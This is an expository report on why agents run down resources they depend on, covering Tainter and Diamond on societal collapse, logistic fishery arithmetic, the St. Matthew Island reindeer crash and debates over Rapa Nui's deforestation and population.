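# Why capable agents sometimes degrade the systems they depend on

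## The question, and how a renewable resource runs down

Animals, firms and societies live on systems that they cannot quickly replace, such as fish stocks, soils, forests and water supplies. Many look after those systems for centuries. Others run them down until the systems can no longer support them, sometimes even when they can see the decline. Archaeologists, ecologists and economists have all tried to explain the difference, and their answers also bear on whether an AI that depended on people would protect what people maintain. In this report, an agent is anything whose actions affect the system it lives on, whether an animal population, a society, a firm, a person or an AI system. Its resource base is the system it draws on and cannot quickly replace, and degradation is a lasting fall in what the resource base can supply.

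The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) gave the puzzle its best-known form in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid loss, within a few decades, of a society's established social and political complexity. Scholars had blamed many such collapses, from Mesopotamia to Rome, on exhausted soils, felled forests or failing water. Tainter thought it odd that these explanations required societies to "sit by and watch" as they weaken. A complex society has central decision-making, officials who pass information along, and the power to move labour and stores. Coping with a bad environment may be among the things it does best. Tainter therefore considered it a leap of faith to assume "idleness in the face of disaster".

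In the same pages, Tainter granted that an environment can deteriorate in ways that existing farming and social arrangements cannot overcome. But he argued that the interesting questions are then about the society and what stopped it from responding, and that pointing to the depleted resource does not answer them.

The geographer Jared Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, took up the challenge in a lecture that became a chapter of the book *Collapse* (2005). Diamond read Tainter as holding that environmental mismanagement could not have caused the ancient collapses, which is a stronger claim than Tainter's text supports. The answer is useful all the same. Diamond sorted the ways a group can go wrong into four failures:

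- The group may fail to anticipate a problem. Viking settlers in Iceland cleared the woods as they had at home in Norway, where heavy clay soils stay put. Iceland's soils were windblown ash, and within a few generations half the topsoil had gone into the sea.
- It may fail to perceive a problem that has arrived. Nobody can see soil nutrients, and a slow trend hides easily inside large yearly swings.
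- It may perceive the problem and fail to try to solve it, which Diamond thought perhaps the commonest failure. Often somebody gains from leaving things as they are. Mining companies in Montana dumped toxic waste into rivers until a 1971 law made them clean up, and afterwards some took out the ore and declared bankruptcy before the bill came.
- It may try and not succeed, because the task is too hard or the effort comes too late.

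A review of *Collapse* from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, argued that Diamond paid too little attention to institutions such as property rights, and that individuals, not societies, make decisions. The objection has some weight, because a society can contain thousands of people who each see the problem and still have no one in a position to act on it.

Tainter later supplied some of the better evidence that rulers do damage the resources they depend on. In *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, Tainter (2006) reviewed the proposed cases and found no confirmed case in which overpopulation or mass consumption had degraded resources and caused a society to collapse. Two cases from Mesopotamia came closest. Under the Third Dynasty of Ur, around 2100 to 2000 BC, the state extended irrigation, and salty groundwater rose into the fields. Crop yields fell from an average of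 2,030 litres per hectare some centuries earlier to 1,134 under the dynasty and 718 by 1700 BC. One specialist, Marvin Powell, has used the written records to question how much salt contributed to the decline. Nearly three thousand years later, the Abbasid caliphs charged farmers a fixed tax regardless of the harvest, and between 788 and 915 the state's revenue fell by 55 percent.

Tainter blamed a failure of feedback. Either news of the failing fields did not reach the government, or the government disregarded it. As yields dropped, the rulers demanded more production, which made the fields worse. Tainter could not explain why they acted so plainly against their own long-term interest.

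### The dependence argument and its five conditions

Tainter's original doubt rests on a common inference about agents of all kinds, that an intelligent agent will not destroy a system it needs. This dependence argument is a sensible default. A family with a single well, for example, does not usually poison it. But the argument assumes five things about the agent, and if any one of them is false, an intelligent agent can destroy a system it currently needs.

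An agent has little reason to maintain a system it will soon stop needing. A tenant in the final month of a lease still needs the roof, but has little reason to repair the gutter. Diamond described international logging companies in the same position. They lease a tract of rainforest, clear it and move on to the next country, because that is profitable once they have paid for the lease.

Agents may also damage a system because they don't know how their actions affect it. A homeowner may shower every morning for years while a slow leak behind the tiles rots the joists. The homeowner depends on those joists and would pay to save them if the damage were visible.

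Knowing that an action will damage a system doesn't prevent the damage unless the agent also gives enough weight to later losses. Drivers who skip oil changes know roughly what they are doing to the engine, but they care more about saving money this month. The immediate need can also be serious. Diamond's example was poor fishermen on tropical reefs who kill fish with dynamite and cyanide because their children have to eat today, even though they know they are destroying their future livelihood.

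An agent may have all of that and still lack power over the total load, which is everything the system's users together take from it or put into it. If one household stops watering its lawn during a drought but the rest of the town keeps its sprinklers on, the reservoir will fall almost as fast as before.

The last condition is having enough time to stop. Someone who stops drinking when they first feel drunk still has the last drink or two to absorb, so they keep getting drunker after they stop.

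Diamond's four failures match these five conditions fairly well. Failures to anticipate and to perceive are gaps in knowledge. A failure to try usually occurs because agents need the resource only briefly, give little weight to the future or can't control what others do. A failure to succeed often comes from having too little time. Each of the later cases, from reindeer on an Alaskan island to AI services that draw on the web, tests one or more of the conditions.

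### How a stock regrows, and how it runs out

Time is the least intuitive of the five, but some simple arithmetic, using two terms from ecology, makes it clearer. Carrying capacity is the largest population or load that a resource base can support indefinitely. A population or load is in overshoot when it has risen above carrying capacity and is drawing down the stock, as a household can spend more than its income until its savings run out.

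The idea goes back at least to Thomas Malthus in 1798, but the modern term owes most to the sociologist William Catton's book *Overshoot* (1980). One chapter, republished by Resilience as *Dependence on Phantom Carrying Capacity* (2005), introduces "phantom" carrying capacity for the part of a population that only a temporary supply keeps alive. Catton's main example was fossil fuel, which he estimated people were burning more than 10,000 times faster than geological processes could replace it. Catton defined human carrying capacity for a given technology and organisation. Tainter replied that this qualifier may make the concept meaningless, since people facing a shortage tend to raise the limit by irrigating, fertilising or working longer hours. The objection is fair for farmland but applies much less to a wild fish stock, because fishers cannot change its breeding rate.

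For such a stock the standard model is the logistic equation:

growth per year = rS(1 − S/K)

S is the size of the stock, K is the carrying capacity of its habitat, and r is the yearly growth rate of a small, uncrowded stock. When S is small there are few parents, so growth is small. When S is close to K, food or space runs short, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth is small again. Growth peaks in between, at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. The same equation in another form shows why:

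growth per year = rK/4 − (r/K)(S − K/2)²

The squared term cannot be negative, so growth is at most rK/4, and it falls further below that maximum as the stock moves away from K/2.

That peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per period that regrowth can replace indefinitely. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace its formal introduction to the fisheries scientist Milner Schaefer in 1954, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Fishery Management* also credits H. Scott Gordon's work from the same year. The sea can support a fish stock of size K, but the maximum sustainable yield is only rK/4 a year. A fleet that takes more than that is in overshoot.

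Take K = 1,000, r = 0.4 and a starting stock of 500. Regrowth is then 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 units a year. A yearly harvest of 100 removes exactly what grows back, and it can go on for ever. Now let the harvest be 110, one tenth more, with the year's regrowth counted before the year's catch:

| Year | Regrowth | Harvest | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 490 |
| 5 | 99 | 110 | 449 |
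| 10 | 96 | 110 | 387 |
| 15 | 87 | 110 | 293 |
| 18 | 72 | 110 | 196 |
| 20 | 51 | 110 | 89 |
| 21 | 33 | 110 | 12 |
| 22 | 5 | 16 (all that is left) | 0 |

After ten years, more than three quarters of the starting stock is still there, and the stock seems to be shrinking by about a dozen units a year. The fishery has less than twelve years left, although extending that trend would suggest another three decades. The rearranged equation gives a yearly loss of 10 + 0.0004(500 − S)². The constant 10 is the original excess. The squared term starts at zero, reaches 4 when the stock is down to 400, and reaches 64 when it is down to 100. Each year's shortfall cuts the next year's regrowth, so a steady excess of one tenth leads to an accelerating decline.

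The catch gives no warning. It stands at 110 for twenty-one years running, and then it is 16.

A harvest of 100 is sustainable only while the stock stays at or above 500 units. If one bad winter kills 50 units and leaves 450, regrowth drops to 99. The harvest then exceeds regrowth, and the stock falls to zero over roughly half a century unless somebody lowers the quota. QuantEcon adds random shocks to a very similar model and shows how easily the fish stock collapses. A harvest of 90 is safer because the stock settles at about 658 units and recovers from any shock that leaves it above about 342.

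According to *Macro analytical models*, a text from India's Central Marine Fisheries Research Institute, the growth curves of real stocks are seldom symmetrical. Modellers put the peak below the halfway point for many finfish and above it for whales. A manager who aims for the exact maximum therefore has to guess where it is.

### Delay, thresholds, open access and discounting

Real fish counts, unlike those in the worked example, have errors. If a survey can be off by 10 percent in either direction, a true fall from 500 to 449 is about the size of the error, and five years pass before the decline can be told apart from survey error. Diamond borrowed the phrase "creeping normalcy" to describe how people's idea of a normal year gradually worsens when each year is only slightly worse than the one before.

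Meanwhile, the cut needed just to halt the decline grows. After ten years, the fleet would have to reduce its harvest from 110 to about 95, or by one seventh. After fifteen years it would have to cut by a quarter, and after twenty by 70 percent. By then, boats, loans and families all depend on a catch of 110. Catton wrote that by the time the danger becomes evident, fishing nations already have people who depend on a harvest that the fish cannot sustain.

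Under the logistic equation, a depleted stock recovers if harvesting stops. If all fishing in the example ended after year 21, with 12 units left, the stock would pass 500 again in thirteen years. Some real populations have a threshold below which they keep shrinking even if nobody harvests them, because deaths outnumber births. Scattered animals may fail to find mates, or predators may take a larger share of the few young that remain. Such a threshold is hard to locate without crossing it, and an agent that waits for unmistakable evidence may get it only after the population has fallen too low to recover.

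So far the fleet has acted as one agent. Fish in the sea are usually a common-pool resource, which many people can use and where what one takes is lost to the others. Under open access, nobody can limit how much the others take. If ten boats split the harvest of 110 equally and one skipper then cuts back from 11 units to 10, the total falls to 109. The stock still runs out, and the skipper earns less than the others every year until it does. If the other nine catch the fish that the skipper left, the stock runs out just as soon as it would have anyway. A University of Leicester treatment of the same model reaches the general conclusion that all the exploiters may share an interest in less fishing, but none gains by holding back if a competitor takes a larger share. Garrett Hardin made this logic famous in 1968, and Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that had found ways to avoid the outcome.

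Controlling the total catch seems to matter in practice. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) now classes 37.6 percent of fish stocks as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), and the FAO's Manuel Barange called insufficient management a bigger cause than illegal fishing. Larger and more productive stocks, which tend to be better managed, do better, and 72.6 percent of landings by volume came from sustainably fished stocks. The share of stocks fished sustainably fell from 64.5 to 62.4 percent in two years, but MSC (2026), which runs a widely used sustainable seafood label, notes that the latest report applies a new method to more stocks, so part of the decline may come from the change in how stocks are assessed.

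Discounting can lead a sole owner to ruin a stock even when the owner knows exactly how many fish are in it. A discount rate measures how quickly a gain loses value to an agent as the wait for it grows. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain loses 5 percent of its value for each year of delay, so 100 units ten years away are worth about 60 today, and 100 units fifty years away about 8. Economists defend discounting because the owner can sell today's catch and invest the money, which may grow faster than the value of fish left in the water.

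Which of the two harvest plans is worth more depends on the discount rate. At a factor of 0.95, taking 100 units a year for ever is worth 2,000 units today, and taking 110 until the stock runs out is worth about 1,456, so a patient owner conserves. At a factor of 0.85, the values are 667 and 710, so the owner does better by depleting the stock. The switch comes at a factor of about 0.89. An owner with a lower factor foresees the empty sea in year 22 and judges, correctly by that rate, that the extra 10 units a year are worth more than the later harvests lost. The mathematician Colin Clark, with whales in mind, showed that far more ordinary rates can have the same effect for animals that breed much more slowly than this imaginary stock.

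## Reindeer on St. Matthew Island

Reindeer make a good baseline because they depend entirely on the plants around them and cannot plan for a winter several years away. St. Matthew is an uninhabited, 332-square-kilometre strip of tundra in the Bering Sea, more than 300 kilometres from the Alaskan mainland. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer there, 24 females and 5 males, as emergency food for the crew of a wartime radio station. The crew departed before the herd was large enough to hunt and left the reindeer on the island.

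The biologist David Klein first surveyed the herd in 1957. He and Whisenhant counted 1,226 reindeer on foot and estimated the herd at 1,350 to allow for animals hidden by fog (Klein and Whisenhant, 1958, *Saint Matthew Island Reindeer-Range Studies*). Klein published the data in 1959 and returned in 1963. Klein (2018) recalled in an oral-history interview that fog ruined the ground counts until the day the ship came to collect the party. The captain lent them two helicopters, and two observers each counted half the island, for a total of about 6,000 reindeer.

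In August 1965 a Coast Guard crew landed to hunt and found bleached skeletons all over the island and a single group of about 40 live reindeer. Klein counted 42 live reindeer the next summer.

| Year | Reindeer | Reindeer per sq km | Ground covered by lichen in study plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 0.1 | no plots yet |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 4 | 74% |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 18 | 13% |
| 1966 | 42 | 0.1 | not reported |
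| 1985 | 0 | 0 | 31% |

Hunger killed nearly all of the herd, and the survivors never bred because they had no fertile male. Klein found only one male among them, with stunted antlers and shrunken testes, and shot it along with nine females for examination. The females were fat and had ovulated normally, but none had conceived since the crash. The last reindeer apparently died in 1982.

### Klein's explanation

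Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, traced the crash to lichens, the reindeer's main winter food. The lichen mat was 8 to 12 centimetres deep on Hall Island, which is about six kilometres away and never had reindeer. St. Matthew's mat was probably similar in 1944. Such a mat builds up over many years, and only a small fraction of it grows back in any one year.

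The lichen mat is also fragile. The lower part of a deep mat is dead, and grazing reindeer pulled it up along with the living layer. Their hooves shattered much of the rest, and the wind blew fragments out to sea. By 1963 the mat on the old winter grounds was seldom more than a centimetre deep and consisted largely of dead pieces that could not regrow.

In the meantime, St. Matthew had no wolves to limit the herd and no other pasture for it to move to, and people shot only 105 reindeer before the crash. On the mainland, wolves kill caribou, the wild form of the same species, and the herds migrate away from worn pasture. The St. Matthew herd grew by an average of 34 percent a year up to 1957 and 28 percent a year from then to 1963, a rate at which a herd doubles in under three years. Earlier studies in Alaska, Sweden and the Soviet Union had found that heavily grazed lichens can take 30 to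 50 years to recover.

Klein compared the herd with published estimates of carrying capacity, which ranged from about 5 to 7 reindeer per square kilometre, or roughly 1,700 to 2,300 animals on an island of this size. The herd would have passed the upper figure by about 1960, and in 1963 it was more than two and a half times as large. The true limit was probably lower, since perhaps half of the island is bare rock.

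The reindeer's condition was a poor guide to the state of their food. In 1957 Klein and Whisenhant reported that lichens had almost disappeared from much of the winter range. Yet all twelve reindeer they shot were in excellent condition, and the large bulls had rump fat three to four inches thick. According to Klein, summer plants, which were still plentiful, determine how big each animal grows, while winter food limits how many can survive. Keeping the herd within its winter food supply would have meant starting to cull around 1957, when the reindeer looked better than almost any others in Alaska.

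By 1963, average body weight had fallen by 38 percent among adult females and 43 percent among adult males. Klein also reported fewer young, with calves down from 75 to 60 per 100 cows and yearlings down from 45 to 26.

The die-off happened in the winter of 1963–64, when nobody was on the island, so Klein reconstructed it from the bones. The marrow cavities were empty, a sign of starvation, and the size of the unborn calves showed that their mothers had died in late February and March. Weather stations on Nunivak and St. Paul, two islands about 400 kilometres away, had recorded their deepest late-winter snow in twenty years. Klein attributed the die-off to four factors acting together: the loss of the lichens, the number of animals competing for what remained, their poor condition in the autumn, and the snow.

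### How long the damage lasted

There was almost no grazing after 1964, so Klein had an unusual chance to watch the range recover. *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1987) reports what he found when he returned to the plots in 1985. St. Matthew had 35 grams of lichen per square metre, while Hall Island had 550. Moss cover on the plots had risen from less than 1 percent in 1957 to 35 percent. The returning lichens were mostly pioneer species that reindeer like less than the ones they had eaten.

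Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, found that in 2005, 41 years after the die-off, St. Matthew's lichen was still at only 12 percent of the Hall Island level. Joly, Jandt and Klein (2009), in *Decrease of lichens in Arctic ecosystems*, noted that the reindeer had left few live fragments from which the forage species could regrow.

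Climate also caused some of the delay, as the title of the 2009 study indicates. Lichens take their moisture from the air and stop growing when they dry out, which can happen within 45 minutes on a sunny day. Warmer, drier summers with less fog therefore slowed their return, which makes it harder to estimate how long the damage from grazing alone would have lasted. But climate does not explain why St. Matthew lost its lichen mat while the neighbouring island, which had much the same weather, kept it.

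Reindeer also overgrazed Alaska's Hagemeister Island, and managers removed them in 1993. *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska* (2020) reports that the island's lichen increased by more than half between 2003 and 2015, and estimates that a grazeable amount may take 34 to 41 years to return.

The St. Matthew measurements come from a handful of small plots, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But an at least eightfold difference in the main winter food four decades later is far too large to attribute to sampling. The herd degraded its range, which Klein's critics also accept. Klein saw no lasting harm to the summer pasture, though, and sedges and grasses spread where lichens had been.

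### Whether the damage caused the crash

Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005) reexamined Klein's data in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* and argued that the weather killed the herd and would have done so whatever the state of the lichens.

Klein's 1968 paper gave the wrong source for its 1957 figure of 75 calves per 100 cows. It cited a sample of 910 animals, but the observers had not counted cows separately in that sample. The figure matches a smaller sample of 219, which contained 75 calves and 99 cows. Klein and Whisenhant had already called that sample "probably biased" because it came mostly from small bands of cows with calves, while cows without calves tended to stay in larger groups. The 1957 estimate for the whole herd was 280 calves and 470 cows, or about 60 calves per 100 cows. The 1963 figure was also 60, so these figures do not show the reported fall in the ratio of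 calves to cows.

The yearling data are harder to interpret, and they matter more, because a shortage of winter food should leave fewer calves alive by their second summer. Klein counted 26 yearlings per 100 cows among live animals in 1963, but the skeletons of animals that died the following winter give a ratio of 65 per 100. Miller and colleagues noted that the two figures average about 46, close to the 1957 level, and concluded that little had changed. An average of two figures this far apart is weak evidence for that, so it remains unclear how well young animals survived.

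The total counts support Miller and colleagues better. Klein had estimated from the yearling ratios that the herd's yearly growth slowed from 29 percent in 1957 to 17 percent in 1963. If growth had declined steadily between those rates, the herd would have reached fewer than 5,000 reindeer by 1963, not the 6,000 counted. The counts would still fit a slowdown in only the last year or two. As for the lost weight, the reindeer of 1963 were about as heavy as those in mainland herds, and the samples were small.

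Miller and colleagues also based their argument on how the herd declined. When food runs short, a herd should first produce fewer calves, then lose more of its young, and shrink over several years. The herd on St. Paul Island declined roughly this way after peaking in 1938 at 19 reindeer per square kilometre, a slightly higher density than St. Matthew ever reached. It lost less than 7 percent in the first year of decline and took twelve years to fall almost to nothing. The St. Matthew herd was still growing fast when it lost 99 percent of its animals in one winter, the largest single-year crash on record for the species.

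Herds can also crash without crowding, because the amount of lichen makes little difference when ice covers it. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, caribou numbers fell by 83 percent in the winter of 1996–97, when snow and ice put the forage out of reach. The density before the decline was only 0.03 animals per square kilometre. Popular Science's *How a rainstorm killed 61,000 reindeer* describes a similar disaster in Siberia in 2013, when November rain froze over the pasture and the animals starved because they could not reach the food underneath.

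Miller and colleagues concluded that the herd would not have crashed in 1963–64 without the extreme winter, and that the same winter would have caused a crash even if lichen had been abundant. They expected that the loss of lichens would eventually have reduced the herd, but over years and perhaps by less in total. They also allowed that poor food might have made some animals die sooner.

The first conclusion is convincing, and Klein had never claimed that the herd would have starved that year in mild weather. The second is much less secure. Miller and colleagues reasoned that if St. Matthew had received the 2.6 metres of snow that fell on St. Paul that winter, or even much less, and the snow had stayed on the ground, its depth alone would have starved 99 percent of the herd. But Klein had reported that the reindeer on St. Paul survived that winter well. Nunivak's herd lost many animals without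 a large die-off. Miller and colleagues do not address this comparison, and their own figures strengthen it. The St. Paul herd had been at about a third of its 1938 density and then lost some 40 percent of its animals the winter before, which left far fewer reindeer competing for the food that the snow left exposed.

The St. Matthew case isn't a clean experiment, because the island had no weather station and may have had a worse winter than its neighbours. Klein later reconstructed the weather with two climatologists, Martha Shulski and John Walsh. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, they found almost constant windstorms in February and March 1964 and a week of wind chills below minus 40 degrees. In the interview, Klein recalled that Walsh's reconstruction showed two weather systems meeting roughly over St. Matthew, with conditions even more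 severe than at St. Paul. The three still concluded that crusted snow had cut the reindeer off from food that was "already depleted".

The two causes plausibly worked together. The reindeer wintered on windswept ground that stayed almost free of snow, where the thickest lichens had grown. Deeper snow elsewhere made the herd more dependent on this ground, but the reindeer had already stripped the lichens there. Plant remains among the skeletons suggested to Klein that crowberry, a low evergreen shrub, was the only food still available in any quantity.

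The number of survivors also suggests that snow was not the only cause of the crash. About 17 in every 100 caribou survived the Bathurst Island crash, while fewer than one in 100 reindeer survived on St. Matthew. The comparison is rough because Bathurst's caribou could walk to other islands over the sea ice.

The herd ruined its winter range, and the effects lasted for decades. The winter of 1963–64 set off the crash, and the ruined range probably made it deadlier. How much deadlier is unknown, because nobody measured the snow or the remaining forage on St. Matthew that winter.

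People easily confuse damage to a resource with the shock that exposes it, because they usually discover both at once. The reindeer had been losing their reserve of winter food since at least 1957, but a run of mild winters hid the loss. A drought can expose earlier damage as the snow did here, which is one reason archaeologists still argue about Rapa Nui.

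## Rapa Nui (Easter Island)

Rapa Nui is a volcanic island of about 164 square kilometres in the south-eastern Pacific, roughly 1,900 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour. Polynesian voyagers settled it around 1200 and found a forest of large palms. Their descendants, the Rapanui, carved hundreds of giant stone statues (moai) and raised many on stone platforms (ahu). A Dutch fleet reached the island on Easter Sunday 1722, and its crews saw grass, shrubs and a few isolated trees. European visitors in that century estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000.

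The best-known explanation is that the islanders destroyed their forest and then their society. It combines three claims that need separate evidence: the palms disappeared, people caused the loss, and the population crashed before 1722. Almost nobody disputes the first claim, but the other two are contested. Losing the forest would not necessarily have caused the population to crash.

### Diamond's account

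Diamond made the story famous with an essay in 1995 and a chapter of *Collapse*. In the essay, he asked, "What were they thinking when they cut down the last palm tree?" (quoted in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin, 2007). In his account, the Rapanui cut down palms to clear fields, provide firewood and move statues. Without big trees, they could no longer build canoes for hunting dolphins offshore. Wind and rain eroded the exposed soil, and harvests shrank. Hunger led to war between clans, the overthrow of the chiefs and, according to Diamond, cannibalism.

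Diamond suggested that the palms had become fewer and smaller over many generations, so by the time somebody cut the last one, palms had long since stopped mattering to the economy and nobody noticed. This is a failure to perceive, one of Diamond's four kinds of failure. Diamond and the archaeologist Barry Rolett later compared dozens of Pacific islands and found that deforestation was worst on dry, cool, remote islands with old soils. Rapa Nui had most of these disadvantages, and Diamond concluded that its people had been unlucky in where they lived rather than unusually careless.

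The archaeologist Jo Anne Van Tilburg has defended this account against critics who, in her view, attack a straw man. She told Scientific American (*Rethinking Easter Island's Historic 'Collapse'*) that Diamond described a series of events, hastened by European contact, that ended in destructive social change, rather than a single crash. She was responding to a study of radiocarbon dates from 11 stone platforms (ahu), which found that the Rapanui were still building platforms after 1722. Van Tilburg doubted that all of the dates reflected construction.

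Her defence is fair to Diamond, and it limits what the newer evidence can refute. Proof that there was no sudden crash in the 1600s would not rule out a slow decline. But a slow decline that Europeans then made worse is a much weaker warning than the one most readers took from the book.

### The Brander and Taylor model

The economists James Brander and Scott Taylor put a version of the story into two equations in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (1998). S is the island's stock of forest and soil, and L is the number of people:

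change in S per decade = rS(1 − S/K) − hLS

change in L per decade = L(cS − m)

The first equation is logistic regrowth minus the harvest. Each person takes a fraction h of the stock per decade, so the harvest rises with the number of people and the amount of forest. In the second equation, people raise more children when the harvest per person is high, and the population would shrink at rate m without forest. Brander and Taylor chose K = 12,000, r = 0.04 and m = 0.1, and their other assumptions make h = 0.000004 and c = 0.000016.

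The population and the forest stock both stop changing at S = m/c = 6,250 and L = (r/h)(1 − S/K), which is about 4,800 people. The population first overshoots this level. Forty settlers in an untouched forest live well, and their numbers grow by about 9 percent a decade. Growth stops only when the stock has fallen to 6,250, because until then each person harvests enough to raise a growing family. By then the island has about 10,000 people, twice as many as regrowth can support, so the stock keeps falling and the population declines for centuries.

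Slow regrowth causes the overshoot. The harvest depends on how much forest is standing, and a forest that took centuries to grow can feed a large population long after the harvest exceeds regrowth. Brander and Taylor set the regrowth rate, r, at 4 percent a decade to represent a slow-growing palm. With r at about 35 percent, closer to the coconut and fan palms of other Polynesian islands, the forest replaces its losses quickly, and the population rises to its limit and barely exceeds it. Brander and Taylor offered this as a reason other islands with similar people had escaped a crash.

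Nobody in the model plans ahead. People divide their time between harvesting and other work according to current returns, no one owns the forest, and no one has fewer children in response to the thinning trees. The model therefore excludes two of the five conditions behind the dependence argument: weight on later losses and power over the total load. It shows that short-sighted people who live on a slow-growing resource will boom and bust, but it can't show that the Rapanui were short-sighted, because it assumes this.

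The dates are also a problem. Brander and Taylor had forty settlers land in the year 400, as many archaeologists then believed. In their model, the population peaks in the thirteenth century and has fallen below 4,000 by 1722, close to what Europeans reported. If the settlers land in 1200 instead, the equations again give between 3,000 and 4,000 people in 1722, but the population is still growing and almost nine tenths of the forest is standing. The number Europeans reported therefore fits a bust or a steady rise equally well. Neither version explains why the palms vanished entirely. Even in the original run, the forest never falls below a third of its starting size, so something else must have hindered the real forest's regrowth.

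### Why the palms did not grow back

About 15 million palms covered the island before people arrived, according to an estimate in Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025). Pollen in lake and wetland mud shows roughly when they disappeared. *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) dates the local clearance to about 1520 to 1620 around the Rano Aroi wetland and about 1350 to 1800 around the crater lake of Rano Kao. The forest took centuries to disappear, and no generation saw more than part of the change.

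The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have long argued that rats did much of the damage. Polynesian rats reached the island in the settlers' canoes and ate the nuts of the palms, which had no defence against them. *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (Hunt and Lipo, 2025) models a rat population that could reach 11.2 million within 47 years. The model starts from a single pair, according to *Archaeology*. If the rats ate 95 percent of the seeds, the palms could not replace themselves.

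The growth rate is plausible, since the rats would need to double only about every two years. The final number is harder to assess. It amounts to nearly 700 rats per hectare across the whole island and is a modeled possibility rather than a count.

Hunt and Lipo were replying to critics, among them Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork, who argued in 2010 that rats had mattered very little compared with human clearing and burning. Some critics had also described rats as a fallback food, eaten after better food ran out. If so, rat bones should become more common in later rubbish heaps. At Anakena, a beach settlement that archaeologists excavated between 1986 and 2005, they became rarer. The accepted manuscript's abstract gives a 93 percent decline, while the published version's abstract reports only that the remains decreased. The decline counts against the fallback-food idea, but it doesn't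 show how many palm seeds the rats ate. Neither Mieth nor Bork seems to have published a reply yet.

Rats alone probably could not have removed the forest in the time available. They eat seeds, and the palms could live for up to 500 years, according to Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals*. A forest that stopped producing young trees in 1250 would still have had many old ones in 1600. People felled and burned the old trees to plant sweet potatoes. Elsewhere in the Pacific, farmers who clear land this way move on when the soil loses fertility and let the trees return. On Rapa Nui, however, a new palm needed around 70 years to bear fruit, and the rats ate most of the fruit.

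Hunt and Lipo also blame the deforestation on a combination of rats and tree cutting. In their account people still bear some responsibility, because they brought the rats, perhaps deliberately as food, and cut the trees. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) found that human population size explained the decline in palm pollen better than climate did. That result cannot separate the effects of tree cutting from those of rats, because people and rats arrived together.

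The rats matter most because they made it hard for the islanders to foresee what clearing land would do. A farmer who cleared a plot expecting it to regrow, as it would have on the ancestral islands, did not choose to destroy a forest. By the time the absence of young palms was obvious, that farmer might well have been dead.

### The evidence from ancient DNA

Those who believe in a population crash usually date it to the 1600s and put the earlier peak at about 15,000 people. The numbers Europeans recorded would then be 10 to 20 percent of the peak. A loss on that scale should be visible in the DNA of the survivors' descendants. When a population becomes very small, later generations share more recent ancestors, so they carry more and longer stretches of identical DNA.

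Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for a genetic trace of the supposed population crash in 15 people whose remains collectors had taken to a Paris museum. They sampled teeth and the dense bone around the inner ear, and confirmed from the genomes that all 15 were Rapanui. Most had probably lived in the 1700s or 1800s, which makes their genomes useful because they date from after the supposed crash but before the well-documented disasters of the 1860s.

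The team used the DNA to estimate the population's effective size over the last 100 generations. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would show the same genetic patterns, and it is usually well below the number of people alive. The estimate was lowest around the time of settlement and then rose steadily.

A curve like this can fit several population histories, so the team also simulated genomes under many of them. Every simulated population shrank at settlement, and some shrank again around the time of the supposed crash. Histories without a second decline matched the real genomes best, while those in which only 10 to 50 percent of the population survived the second decline did not match.

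This is strong evidence against a population loss of 80 or 90 percent, but weaker evidence against smaller losses. The main test compared losses of at least half with smaller ones, so a loss of a quarter remains possible. A second test, which used long stretches of DNA that a person had inherited in identical form from both parents, ruled out only losses of about 80 percent or more. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also say that their data cannot measure ecological damage.

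The causes of the island's later population collapse are not in doubt. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders took a third of the islanders. Smallpox followed, and the number of Rapanui fell to about 110.

### What the radiocarbon dates can show

Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon dates. More people light more fires and leave more rubbish, so a century with more people should, on average, yield more dated samples. Each date is a spread of possible years, and archaeologists add the spreads together to produce a curve they use as a proxy for population.

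Lima and colleagues built such a curve from 244 dates at 95 sites and found two declines before European contact, in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. They fitted logistic models to the curve. A model with a fixed carrying capacity explained 61 percent of the variation, while models that let carrying capacity change with palm cover or climate explained about 90 percent.

Lima and colleagues' explanation differs from Diamond's, though. They thought a drying climate had cut harvests just as the population was nearing its limit, when even a small cut leaves many people short of food. They saw forest loss as a result of demand for farmland, and "not a cause in itself" of the declines.

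A year later, DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, argued that the method had produced the declines. Archaeologists use a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon years to calendar years, because the two do not match evenly. Where this curve is steep, as it is between about 1375 and 1500, a common way of scaling the dates produces a false peak, and the years after it look like a decline. DiNapoli and colleagues also objected to the sample because it included about 70 dates from ceremonial sites, which reflect the history of a cult more than the number of people, and treated the single settlement at Anakena as about 15 separate sites.

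Their own analysis used 201 radiocarbon dates from 47 places with houses or signs of food production. They fitted four logistic models of population, one with a fixed carrying capacity and three that let it vary with palm cover, climate or both. For each model, they drew 250,000 sets of parameter values, simulated the radiocarbon dates each set would have left, and kept the 1,000 sets that came closest to the curve of real dates. None of the fitted models showed a fall in population before 1722, and the rises and dips in the real curve all lay within the range that chance and calibration would produce.

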